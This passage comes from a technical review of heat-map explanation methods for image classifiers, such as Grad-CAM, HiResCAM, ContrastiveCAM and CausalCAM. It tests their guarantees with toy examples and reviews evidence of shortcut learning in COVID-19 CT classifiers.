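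If they chose sigmoid cross-entropy with the sign reversed, which is one of the two versions that work, only 0.09 of the beak's score of 2.63 comes from its support for spoonbill. The other 2.54 comes from its effect against flamingo. The first part is small because it is multiplied by $1-\sigma_P$, which shrinks as the network's confidence in P rises.

In a modified version of the example, the picture contains two features, each with activation 1. The first raises the logit of P by 2 and leaves Q unchanged, while the second lowers the logit of Q by 2 and leaves P unchanged. Softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so the two features matter equally, and masking either one lowers the probability of P from 0.98 to 0.88.

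| Method | Supports P | Counts against Q |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM for P | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2020 contrast map | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| CausalCAM, sigmoid, sign reversed | 0.24 | 2.24 |
| CausalCAM, softmax, as printed | −0.04 | 1.96 |

Grad-CAM misses the feature that counts against Q. Both versions of CausalCAM that passed the first test have nearly the opposite problem. One scores the feature that supports P about a ninth as high as the feature that counts against Q, and the other version drops the feature that supports P altogether. Only the 2020 contrast map scores the two features equally, and it needs just one backward pass and no division of features into causal and contextual ones.

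## What differences and agreement between heat maps can prove

The 2020 contrast map is roughly the difference between two classes' Grad-CAM maps. For some networks, such differences provably determine the model's answer. Other researchers instead keep the regions on which several methods agree. There is no comparable proof for agreement, and methods can agree only because they share a flaw.

### A map that adds up to the logit

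To prove anything about a heat map, one needs a fixed relation between the map and the network's output. Grad-CAM often has none, because it averages the gradient over each activation map. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed a map without this averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient and adds the products over the channels:

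$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

The proof covers networks in which the last convolutional layer feeds directly into a single linear layer. That layer computes each logit $y^c$ as a weighted sum of all the activations plus a bias $b^c$. The gradient of the logit with respect to each activation is therefore that activation's weight, so the score $H^c_{ij}$ is the part of the logit that comes from cell $(i,j)$, and the scores add up to $y^c - b^c$. Setting every activation in one cell to zero lowers the logit by exactly that cell's score.

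Grad-CAM can fail badly on the same network. For example, suppose a channel has two cells with activations 2 and 1 and weights −1 and 3. The logit is −2 + 3 = 1, and HiResCAM scores the cells −2 and 3. Grad-CAM averages the two weights to 1, so it scores the cells 2 and 1. It gives the higher score to the cell that lowers the logit, and its scores add up to 3 instead of the logit's value of 1.

Draelos and Carin measured the distance between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps on 1,449 photographs, using variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. The average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both on the ResNet variant. HiResCAM's error was 0 only because the proof had made HiResCAM the standard of comparison. They also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers, who for most classes judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object, although it was the less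 accurate map. For aeroplanes, 60% of the answers rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the object, and 14% chose the HiResCAM map.

The error can matter in medicine. For two lung findings on chest CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (2021) traces such mistakes to Grad-CAM's averaging step.

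Many popular networks, including ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets, avoid this problem because they reduce each activation map to its average before the linear layer (global average pooling). Every cell of a channel then has the same weight, so averaging the gradients changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same heat map at the last convolutional layer of these networks, and they had to remove the pooling from their two test networks to measure a difference. Neither method has a guarantee for VGG-16, which has several linear layers with ReLUs between them.

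The guarantee is also narrower than Draelos and Carin's claim that HiResCAM highlights "only the locations the model used". The proof concerns cells of the last layer, which carry information from their surroundings as well.

### Why only differences between classes count

A heat map can fully account for one class's logit without explaining the classifier's answer. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) starts from the fact that softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. A HiResCAM map sums to its logit, so if we add the same grid of numbers $M$ to every class's map, every logit rises by the sum of $M$ and the probabilities stay the same. $M$ can be any grid, including one that highlights an empty patch of sky.

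This means that two networks can give the same probabilities but very different maps, even though each network's weights determine its maps. In the toy example with two birds, we can raise the weight of the pink body from 1 to 10 for both spoonbill and flamingo. The probabilities stay the same for every picture because both birds' scores rise by the same amount. But the spoonbill map, whether from Grad-CAM or HiResCAM, now scores the body 10 and the beak 2, and anyone who read it would conclude that the network relies mainly on the body.

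Setpal and Liu remove this ambiguity by subtracting. The ContrastiveCAM of class $k$ against class $k'$ is the difference between their HiResCAM maps:

$$C_{(k,k')} = H^k - H^{k'}$$

The proof that it is unique takes one line. If every map has gained the same $M$, then

$$(H^k + M) - (H^{k'} + M) = H^k - H^{k'}$$

To show that these differences fix the probability, one divides the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{y^k}$ and then replaces each difference of logits with the sum over the corresponding map:

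$$p_k = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} e^{-(y^k - y^{k'})}} = \frac{1}{\sum_{k'} \exp\big(-\sum_{ij} C_{(k,k')\,ij}\big)}$$

The last step requires a linear layer without biases. With biases, each exponent also includes the difference $b^k - b^{k'}$, which is the same for every picture.

For spoonbill against flamingo, the ContrastiveCAM is 2 − (−2) = 4 for the beak and 1 − 1 = 0 for the body. The total is 4, so the network gives spoonbill a probability of $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.98. The altered network, with body weights of 10, has the same ContrastiveCAM. A cell that scores 0 against every rival class has no effect on the probability, which is consistent with the masking results for the body.

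"Unique" has a narrow meaning here, though. The subtraction cancels whatever all the classes share, but the probability depends only on each map's total, not on where the score sits. Suppose a network with global average pooling gets an extra layer that only slides every activation map three cells to the left, with cells that leave on one side re-entering on the other. The averages do not change, so the network gives the same logits for every picture, but its ContrastiveCAM now marks a patch of water three cells away from the beak. The proofs establish how the last layer's cells produce the answer, but finding out which part of the picture produced those cells requires changing the picture.

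For two classes and a network with global average pooling, the ContrastiveCAM equals the 2020 contrast map up to a positive factor, as long as negative values are not set to zero. A network with a single sigmoid output, such as a diagnostic network that answers one yes-or-no question, has no second map to subtract, but Setpal and Liu show that its HiResCAM is already contrastive.

### Which rival to subtract

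With a thousand classes, each answer has 999 ContrastiveCAMs. Setpal and Liu merge them into one map by subtracting the average of all the classes' maps from the chosen class's map. The merged map is still unaffected by $M$, but it no longer determines the chosen class's probability. If the chosen class has a logit of 3 and its two rivals have −1 and 0, its probability is 0.94. If the rivals instead have 3 and −4, its probability is 0.50, even though the average of the three logits, and therefore the total of the merged map, is the same.

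Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, had already tried three ways of merging. They run Grad-CAM on the class's logit minus a summary of the rival logits. The summary is the mean, the maximum, or a smooth compromise called log-sum-exp. In the toy example with a fox as the third class, the channel weights are:

| Map for spoonbill | Beak | Body |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 1 |
| ContrastiveCAM against flamingo | 4 | 0 |
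| ContrastiveCAM against fox | 2 | 1 |
| DiffGradCAM, mean | 3 | 0.5 |
| DiffGradCAM, maximum | 2 | 1 |
| DiffGradCAM, log-sum-exp | 2.54 | 0.73 |

The maximum version compares the spoonbill with the fox, because the fox's logit of 0 is higher than the flamingo's −1. Only the log-sum-exp version explains a quantity that depends on the class's probability $p$ alone. That quantity, the class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other classes' logits, equals the log-odds $\log(p/(1-p))$ up to a constant.

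Piland and colleagues nevertheless recommend the mean for tasks with many classes, because it varies less. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs and four ordinary networks, the mean version was almost identical to Grad-CAM, with a mean squared difference below 0.001 on maps scaled from 0 to 1. The maximum version differed by 0.03 to 0.09. They count the match with Grad-CAM as a success, but it also means subtracting the average rival removes almost nothing from the map.

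This is probably a result of how networks learn. In each step of ordinary softmax training, the changes to the last layer's weights sum to exactly zero over the classes. The sum of the weights therefore stays close to its small starting value, and so does the average map. In an ordinary network, all thousand classes have little in common, but two of them may still share a lot, such as a pink body. Comparing a class with the average of its 999 rivals leaves those shared features in the map, and removing the pink body requires a comparison with the flamingo specifically.

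A network can be trained to produce a large shared map. Piland and colleagues trained networks to put their heat maps on the border of the image. These networks were 97.7% accurate at telling real irises from fakes, compared with 97.2% for networks trained with sensible maps. They also fine-tuned the four ImageNet networks in this way and measured how much each kind of map changed. Grad-CAM maps changed by a mean squared difference of 0.10 to 0.25. Maps from the mean version of DiffGradCAM changed by only 0.04 to 0.06 on three of the networks, but by 0.12 on the fourth, ConvNeXt, where Grad-CAM maps changed about as much.

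So subtraction protects against this particular deception, at least on some networks, but not against deception in general. The sliding layer described above would make a contrastive map misleading just as easily.

A heat map can also mislead without any intent to deceive. Setpal and Liu show pictures classified by a network trained to keep its Grad-CAM map on the object. HiResCAM highlighted the object, yet the network chose the class that usually goes with the background, and ContrastiveCAM placed most of the difference between the classes in the background. These are selected examples, so they show that this failure occurs but not how often.

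Setpal and Liu overstate the difference between ContrastiveCAM and DiffGradCAM, which builds on Grad-CAM, when they claim that their two proofs hold for the first but not the second. Subtraction cancels a shared map in both methods. On networks with global average pooling, including the ResNet-50 in their main experiments, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce the same map before the ReLU, so the mean version of DiffGradCAM is Setpal and Liu's merged map multiplied by $K/(K-1)$ for $K$ classes. ContrastiveCAM and DiffGradCAM really differ only on networks that have several linear layers or whose last layer weights each cell separately.

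### Context or cause?

The 2021 method treats the features that separate P from Q as context and subtracts them. If Setpal and Liu's argument is right, only these features can affect a choice between P and Q. Prabhushankar and AlRegib, who invented the 2021 method, have since come close to this view. *VOICE* (2024) states that deleting the features in a contrast map changes the prediction. This is an assumption of their theory, not an experimental result, but it is hard to reconcile with calling the same features context.

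Some of the conflict comes from different definitions of "context". Setpal and Liu (2026) define it as whatever lies outside the object. A spoonbill's beak is therefore part of the object under their definition, but it is context under the 2021 one. A lake can be context under both. Neither definition establishes whether a feature changes the model's answer.

The remaining disagreement is about the model, and masking can settle it. In the softmax network with two birds, the answer depends on the beak and not on the body, however "context" is defined. It would depend on both if the same two logits each passed through their own sigmoid, as in networks that can report several diseases at once. The probability of spoonbill would then be 0.95 for the whole picture, 0.88 without the body and 0.73 without the beak. In this network the body is a cause of the answer "spoonbill", whatever its effect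 on flamingo, so a map of the spoonbill logit alone is the right one to read.

Whether shared features matter therefore depends on how the network turns logits into answers. The beak matters in both networks, so a method that removed every feature that distinguishes the two birds would be wrong about both networks.

### What ensembles measure

Unlike CausalCAM, most ensembles of heat maps combine several answers to the same question, in the hope that their errors cancel.

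MetaCAM, by Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023), adds up the heat maps from several methods, each scaled from 0 to 1, and keeps the pixels with the highest totals. They call this a consensus, but a pixel can have a high total even when the methods disagree. For example, a pixel that three methods score 1, 1 and 0 has a total of 2, so it ranks above a pixel that all three score 0.6, which has a total of 1.8.

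MetaCAM uses a score called ROAD to decide how many pixels to keep. ROAD removes pixels by replacing them with noisy blends of their neighbours, then compares the network's confidence after removing the least important pixels with its confidence after removing the most important ones. For the cat in a picture of a cat and a dog, MetaCAM scored 0.393, while the eleven separate methods scored between −0.101 and 0.172. Part of that gap comes from using the same score to choose the cut-off and to evaluate the result. The other methods also improved when their cut-offs were chosen this way, though MetaCAM still scored higher.

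MetaCAM's best score rose from 0.295 to 0.393 when Kaczmarek and colleagues added EigenCAM to the combination, even though EigenCAM highlighted the dog, which was the wrong animal. Adding a map of random noise to the original combination raised the score to 0.314. The researchers suggest that bad maps force the method to keep only the pixels with the strongest consensus, and the best cut-off did fall from 19% of the pixels to 10% with EigenCAM and 15% with noise. But if a map of the wrong animal can raise the score, a higher score is not evidence that the methods agree on the right one.

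Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, average Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM++, a variant that uses higher-order gradients, and keep the top 10% of pixels. Their network tells live faces from fakes such as printed photographs and masks. On 4,000 test images, they kept only the selected pixels and measured the loss of confidence:

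| Pixels kept (10% of the image) | Average drop in confidence | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-CAM | 15.43% | 15.90% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 21.21% | 27.05% |
| Random region | 26.42% | 26.90% |
| Grad-CAM | 28.75% | 35.33% |
| HiResCAM | 37.08% | 50.58% |

The ensemble clearly did best, but two of its three parts did worse than random regions, a comparison Shadman and colleagues don't mention. Either those two maps missed what the network uses, or something else about them hurt their results on the test, such as the shape of the pieces that remain. Either way, the result doesn't show that agreement among the three maps is a sign that they are correct.

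The gap between Grad-CAM and HiResCAM is also odd, since the network is a DenseNet and the two should coincide at its last convolutional layer. The gap may arise because common software reads a DenseNet's activations just before a final ReLU, which breaks the equality.

Fusion-CAM makes agreement an explicit part of the formula. Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues (2026) suppose that a region is reliable when a gradient method and a masking method both highlight it. They use Grad-CAM and Score-CAM, which masks the image with each activation map and weights the map by the class score that results. After removing the weakest 10% of the Grad-CAM map, they add the two maps, each weighted by how well the network recognises the class when it sees only what that map highlights. They then compare this sum with the Score-CAM map. If the two have values $L_1$ and $L_2$ at a pixel, and $d = |L_1 - L_2|$,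 the final value is

$$(1-d)\max(L_1, L_2) + d\,\frac{L_1+L_2}{2} = \frac{L_1+L_2}{2} + \frac{d(1-d)}{2}$$

The left side is their formula, which they describe as reinforcing agreement. The right side is the same formula, rearranged to show that agreement adds no bonus. When the maps agree perfectly, $d$ is 0 and the result is the plain average. The bonus added to that average is largest when the maps differ by 0.5. A pixel with a value of 0.5 in both maps ends up at 0.5, and so does a pixel with 1 in one map and 0 in the other. The two maps are also not independent evidence, because one of them already contains the other.

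Fusion-CAM still did well when Dekdegue and colleagues multiplied ImageNet pictures by its heat map. The class score fell by 13.25% on average, compared with 26.32% for Grad-CAM and 20.13% for Score-CAM. Simply adding the two maps already brought the drop to 17.96%. Fusion-CAM weights the maps by the network's score on masked pictures, which resembles this test, so some advantage was to be expected. It scored 19.26 on ImageNet in a test less like its weighting method, where the highest-scoring pixels are deleted first. That was slightly worse than Grad-CAM's 18.23 (lower is better).

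VOICE maps how much the contrast maps for a single image differ from one another. Prabhushankar and AlRegib compute a contrast map, as in the 2020 paper, against every class with a probability above 0.00001, then take the variance at each pixel. They interpret high variance as uncertainty about the explanation. In the bull-mastiff picture, the variance is high at the snout, which other breeds share.

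Before any ReLU or rescaling, VOICE is also the variance of the ordinary Grad-CAM maps of the candidate classes. Each set of contrast weights is $\sum_c p_c\alpha_k^c - \alpha_k^Q$, and the sum is the same for every $Q$, so it does not affect the variance. The variance is 0 where all the candidate classes have the same score, which is exactly where ContrastiveCAM is 0 for every pair. In the toy example with a fox, the variance is 2.67 for the beak and 0.22 for the body. It is higher for the beak because the answer depends on the beak, even though the beak's role is not in doubt.

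VOICE may still help to detect mistakes, although it does not identify the features that caused them. On 500 ImageNet pictures, the overlap between VGG-16's Grad-CAM map and its variance map averaged 0.39 when the network was right and 0.52 when it was wrong. Most other combinations of network and method showed the same pattern. The Swin Transformer with Grad-CAM++ showed the opposite, 0.21 when right and 0.18 when wrong, until Prabhushankar and AlRegib raised the threshold for counting a pixel as highlighted.

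### Agreement without independence

Three methods that each wrongly highlight a region 20% of the time will all do so in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, and in 20% if they make the same errors. Methods in the Grad-CAM family are much closer to making the same errors, because they start from the same activation maps and the gradient of the same logit.

In the toy example, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM both give the body a score of 1, so their average is also 1, yet masking the body doesn't change the probability. Adding more methods based on the spoonbill logit would increase the agreement without making the result more accurate. Even a masking method would give the same result if it measured the logit, and would differ only if it measured the probability. The ensemble therefore needs a method that measures an output other than the spoonbill logit.

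The fine-tuned networks of Piland and colleagues show the same thing on real images. Training that moved the Grad-CAM maps also moved those of HiResCAM and XGradCAM, another member of the family. On ResNet-50, Inception and ConvNeXt, these last two changed by identical amounts to four decimal places. That is what one would expect with global average pooling, where they are the same map under two names. An ensemble containing both would count one vote twice. (Grad-CAM should match them too, but its figure on ResNet-50 was 0.232 and theirs was 0.217, probably because of some difference in implementation.)

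Disagreement between heat maps is often more informative than agreement. If two maps are meant to split the same logit among the same cells and they differ, at least one is wrong. Both can be right when they are used for different questions, as with the contrasts against flamingo and fox.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

There are also limits on what a whole class of explanations can reveal, however well anyone combines them. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can infer from the scores how a model's output changes when one feature changes. They consider methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output over some baseline, such as a black image. It is linear if, whenever the model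 is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Two of the most widely used methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the example.

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes that the user asks about. Second, the class of possible models includes a wide range of piecewise linear functions, as ReLU networks of reasonable size do.

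Under these assumptions, no rule for reading the scores can reliably distinguish two kinds of behaviour near the example, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". A random guess that picks "rises" with probability $q$ is right about rising models with probability $q$ and about falling models with probability $1-q$, so the two probabilities add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a rule based on the scores cannot guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

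A model with a single feature shows why. Suppose the feature is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example, and the model's output is also 0 at the baseline and 1 at the example. Completeness then requires a score of 1. But one model's output may rise steadily from 0 to 1, while another's climbs to 3 halfway and is falling when the feature reaches 1. Raising the feature slightly from 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's, even though the score is 1 for both. Likewise, a score of 0 does not mean the model ignores the feature.

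This worst-case result does not imply that every SHAP map is wrong. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets that included images.

The theorem does not directly apply to Grad-CAM, which has no baseline and whose scores generally do not add up to the required difference. HiResCAM on a network with one linear layer comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. Its scores are complete at the last convolutional layer, with all activations at zero as the baseline. But the network is linear from that layer to the logit, and linear models are not rich enough for the theorem. This linearity is why HiResCAM can predict exactly how zeroing a cell changes a logit, and ContrastiveCAM how it changes the difference between two logits.

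Neither avoids the problem when the question is about the picture, because the layers between the pixels and that last grid are far from linear. The gradient's exemption doesn't help much either. Bilodeau and colleagues find plain gradients more reliable than SHAP or Integrated Gradients for very small changes, but note that gradients can fail for larger ones, and removing a beak is a large change. They recommend stating exactly which change matters, then running the model many times with that change made.

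## Evidence from medical images with few classes or few labels

Prabhushankar and AlRegib tested CausalCAM, their 2021 method, on chest CT scans with two classes, "COVID-19" and "not COVID-19". They masked part of each scan and ran a network on the rest. The results clearly favour CausalCAM when one network makes the masks but are mixed when another does. In one of the two scans they show, the region CausalCAM marks as causal lies far from the visible disease, so either the network relies on something other than the disease or the map is wrong.

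### The COVID-19 experiment

The scans come from a public collection that Yang, He and colleagues (2020) describe in *COVID-CT-Dataset*. Prabhushankar and AlRegib give its size as 349 positive and 463 negative scans. They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-169 on it. The number in each network's name is its number of layers.

For each test scan, they made a heat map, blacked out every pixel that scored below a threshold, and recorded whether the network still gave the correct diagnosis. They repeated this for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 in steps of 0.01, which makes 71 thresholds, although the paper reports 81. They did the same with Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++.

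A mask that keeps more of the scan has an advantage, so they also measured how much each mask kept. They used Huffman coding, which compresses an image by giving the shortest codes to the most common pixel values, so a mostly black image compresses well. The size of a mask is the number of bits needed to encode the masked scan, divided by the number needed for the whole scan.

The paper's main result is that, on average, CausalCAM's regions need 15% fewer bits than Grad-CAM's and give 3% higher accuracy, but it doesn't explain how it computed these averages. Its tables, which cover five thresholds and masks from two of the networks, support the first figure better than the second. Compared with Grad-CAM's, CausalCAM's masks were smaller by 15 percentage points for ResNet-18 and 17 for ResNet-34. Other networks were 4.2 points more accurate on the ResNet-18 masks but 0.8 points less accurate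 on the ResNet-34 masks, an average gain of 1.7 points.

Bits are also an imperfect measure of area. The air around a patient's body is black on a CT scan, and a black pixel stays black whether or not the mask keeps it. A heat map could therefore spread over the dark background while adding almost no bits, so a region with a lower bit count is not necessarily more compact.

Prabhushankar and AlRegib's "deletion" test keeps the highlighted pixels instead of removing them, so it measures whether a region is sufficient rather than necessary. Their "insertion" test keeps the low-scoring pixels, which comes closer to testing necessity. CausalCAM also did better on the insertion test, according to the paper, but the only evidence is a plotted curve.

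They measured accuracy because, with two classes, the predicted probability rarely fell much even when most of the scan was removed. Accuracy compares the network's prediction with the patient's true diagnosis, but an explanation should account for the network's prediction on the whole scan. If the network wrongly classifies the whole scan as negative and then classifies the masked scan as positive, the mask counts as a success even though it changed the prediction it was supposed to explain.

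The paper also doesn't report the networks' accuracy on whole scans or on random regions of the same size, both of which would be useful comparisons. The second matters because random regions beat Grad-CAM in the face experiment by Shadman and colleagues.

### Showing one network's masks to another

In a second experiment, Prabhushankar and AlRegib made masks with one network and tested the other four on the masked scans. With masks from ResNet-18, CausalCAM beat Grad-CAM in 19 of 20 comparisons (four networks at five thresholds). With masks from ResNet-34, CausalCAM won 10 of 20 according to the paper's text, but the printed table shows 7 wins, 2 ties and 11 losses.

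These comparisons use the same threshold for both methods, which puts CausalCAM at a disadvantage because its masks are smaller. At a threshold of 0.1, ResNet-18's CausalCAM masks keep 55% of the bits and its Grad-CAM masks keep 78%. Comparing CausalCAM at 0.1 with Grad-CAM at 0.3 is fairer because the masks then keep nearly the same share of bits (54.6% and 53.3% for ResNet-18, 65.3% and 65.8% for ResNet-34). The table gives CausalCAM's accuracy minus Grad-CAM's, in percentage points.

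| Masks made by | Shown to | Same threshold (average of five) | Matched size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | +2.9 | +8.4 |
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | +7.0 | +3.0 |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-121 | +1.0 | +3.4 |
| ResNet-18 | DenseNet-169 | +5.8 | +3.4 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-18 | +0.2 | +3.0 |
| ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 | −3.4 | −9.4 |
| ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | +0.7 | +4.9 |
| ResNet-34 | DenseNet-169 | −0.6 | +2.0 |

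When masks are matched in size, CausalCAM wins all four comparisons that use ResNet-18's masks and three of the four that use ResNet-34's, losing only when ResNet-50 receives the masks from ResNet-34. The pattern is the same for two other pairs of thresholds that give masks of similar size (0.2 against 0.4, and 0.3 against 0.5). CausalCAM therefore does better in a fair comparison than in the one the paper reports.

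Every accuracy in the tables is a multiple of 1/203, so the test set evidently had 203 scans. One scan changes accuracy by about half a percentage point, so small differences could be luck. *Targeted Self Supervision for Classification on a Small COVID-19 CT Scan Dataset* (2020) has a test set of the same size, dividing 746 scans into 543 for training and 203 for testing. But the 746-scan version of the dataset has 397 negatives, not the 463 that Prabhushankar and AlRegib report. Yang and colleagues give both numbers in one paper, and the difference of 66 equals the number of negatives they took from two of their four sources. Prabhushankar and AlRegib probably used the smaller version and quoted the size of the larger one.

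With 203 scans, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{203}} \approx 0.032$$

or 3.2 points. The error of a difference between two masks depends on how often exactly one of them leads to the right answer. If that happens for a fifth of the scans, the standard error of the difference is about 3.1 points. Only two of the eight matched differences are more than twice as large, and they point in opposite directions (+8.4 and −9.4). The true error is probably somewhat higher, because some patients contributed several scans.

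The 19 wins out of 20 are weaker evidence than they seem because the 20 comparisons are not independent. All of them use the same test scans, and each mask at a higher threshold is part of the mask at the threshold below. The results come from two mask-making networks, and the method clearly helped with one of them.

Even a consistent win would not show which features the networks used. If other networks can diagnose a masked scan, the region the mask keeps must contain something that helps them, but the network that made the mask may have relied on something else. All five networks also learned from the same collection. If the positive scans in it tended to have a grey corner, every network could learn to use the corner, and a mask that kept it would transfer well.

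### Regions away from the disease

Prabhushankar and AlRegib show CausalCAM maps for two patients with COVID-19. In the first scan, Grad-CAM misses the diseased area, which they circled, and CausalCAM highlights a region at the bottom right. ResNet-18 classified the scan correctly from either method's region alone but was more confident with CausalCAM's. In the second scan, the two methods highlight different regions, and the network was equally confident with each. They concluded that causal features help the network classify and that context features make a map easier for people to interpret.

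Prabhushankar and AlRegib claimed more bluntly in their 2023 lecture on causality that "the networks are looking at incorrect regions to make the best predictions!" This assumes that the CausalCAM map correctly marks the regions the network relies on, and so has exposed a shortcut. But CausalCAM may have marked the wrong regions, and the network may rely on something else. Two scans that they chose as illustrations are not enough to show which is true, or how often it happens.

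### Shortcuts in COVID-19 images

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives good reason to suspect shortcuts in networks that diagnose COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Many such networks learned from positive images collected in one place and negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues call this near worst-case confounding, because any systematic difference between the two sources predicts the diagnosis.

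They trained networks in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from one American hospital. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from Spain. Training on the Spanish images, whose positives and negatives came from the same region, did not eliminate the gap. Simpler models had the same problem.

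Heat maps suggested some possible shortcuts. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, and laterality markers (letters that show which side of the body is which). To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues edited the images, swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the marker more common among positives and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect.

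This is much stronger evidence than a heat map alone, because the edit changed only the feature that the map had highlighted, and the random patches showed that the network was not just reacting to a pasted rectangle. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that a network can pass a test at a new hospital and still use shortcuts, since some shortcuts work there too. For example, their networks could tell a patient's sex from X-rays in both datasets, which would help predict COVID-19 wherever it is more common in one sex.

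They note that researchers have assembled CT datasets, such as COVID-CT, in the same way. Yang and colleagues took its positive scans from figures in preprints about COVID-19. The 397 negatives came from MedPix, an online database of medical images, and PubMed Central, an archive of published articles. No source contributed both positives and negatives. *CCT*, a paper on another classifier trained on the collection, reports that some images also carry marks.

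A classifier can use image quality as a shortcut when quality differs between positives and negatives. When readers of the dataset worried that figures in papers are of lower quality than original scans, Yang and colleagues replied that an experienced radiologist can diagnose even from a smartphone photograph of a scan. That may be true, but it does not address this shortcut.

They also tested networks on original hospital scans, which provide better evidence. A DenseNet-169 trained with the 349 positive scans from papers reached 79.5% accuracy. However, this test had the same flaw as the training data. All 173 positive scans came from four patients in one collection. Of the 168 negatives, 164 came from LUNA, a lung cancer dataset that had also supplied 36 of the training negatives, so a network could have done well by recognising LUNA scans.

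Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Factors determining generalization in deep learning models for scoring COVID-CT images*, looked for such differences directly by averaging all the positive scans in COVID-CT into one image and all the negative scans into another. The corners were light grey in the positive average and black in the negative one. Corners contain no lung, so a network that uses them is relying on something other than signs of the disease. In a dataset that Horry and colleagues collected from a single Iranian hospital, the two averages matched in brightness and contrast.

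They then trained a DenseNet-121 on each dataset and tested it on the others. Without any preprocessing, the network that had learned from COVID-CT scored:

| Test scans | Accuracy | Positives it got right | Negatives it got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-CT | 69.0% | 89% | 50% |
| COVIDNet-CT-2A (many sources) | 51.2% | 97% | 9% |
| MID-CT (one Iranian hospital) | 50.2% | 92% | 11% |
| SARS-COV-2 (Brazilian clinics) | 52.7% | 56% | 50% |

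Accuracy was close to chance on every other dataset. Horry and colleagues also cite a similar result from *COVID-19 detection in CT images with deep learning* (Silva, Luz and colleagues, 2020), which reports a fall from 87.68% to 56.16% when the data changed.

But the 69% on COVID-CT itself does not fit the shortcut explanation well. If the corners revealed the diagnosis, the network should have been nearly perfect on scans from the same collection. Horry and colleagues describe an X-ray study by Maguolo and colleagues in which a network almost perfectly separated COVID-19 images from a control group even after the lungs had been removed from every image. The shortcuts in COVID-CT must be weaker or harder to learn. The network may also have failed elsewhere because it had learned little from a few hundred scans of uneven quality. Horry and colleagues put much of the blame on image quality.

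Shortcuts also depend on how people collect the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests datasets with classifiers that can each detect only one kind of difference, such as sharpness. If such a classifier can separate positives from negatives, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an X-ray collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

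### A faithful map or a faulty one

The networks in the 2021 experiment probably had shortcuts available and may well have used them, but that doesn't mean CausalCAM found them. The features its formula highlights depend on a loss and a sign that the paper doesn't specify. A grey corner also separates positives from negatives, so it is context under the 2021 definition and the method should subtract it.

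The best evidence for the bottom-right region is that ResNet-18's confidence score for COVID-19 rose when the rest of the scan was blacked out, but this evidence may be weaker than it seems. Horry and colleagues' network classified about 90% of the negative scans in two unfamiliar datasets as positive. A scan that is black except for one patch is also unfamiliar, and both patients shown had COVID-19. If ResNet-18 had the same tendency, it might have classified these scans as positive whatever the patch contained. Running the network on an entirely black image, and on other patches of the same size, would have tested this.

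A better test, modeled on DeGrave and colleagues' experiment, would be to paste the bottom-right region from a positive scan into a negative one and compare the effect with that of random patches. If the region changed the network's prediction and the random patches did not, the map would have highlighted a real cause of that prediction. The 2021 paper reports no such swap. The evidence that networks trained on COVID-CT are likely to use shortcuts is therefore much stronger than the evidence that CausalCAM shows where those shortcuts are.

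Even a network that used no shortcuts could not have learned to distinguish COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias in these scans. The radiologist whom Yang and colleagues consulted explained that a CT scan can show viral pneumonia but not which virus caused it. During the outbreak, most viral pneumonia was COVID-19, so the scans were useful for diagnosis. The link between the image and the label would weaken once other viruses became more common.

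### C-CAM: causes as locations

CausalCAM analyses a network after training, but other methods build causal ideas into the training itself. One of these, *C-CAM* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2022), is designed to outline organs on medical scans using only image-level labels, which list the organs in a picture but not their locations. The usual approach is to train a classifier on these labels and treat its heat map as a rough outline. This works badly in the abdomen, where the liver, the spleen and both kidneys appear in nearly every picture, so a classifier can learn that a kidney is present without learning which part of the picture is the kidney.

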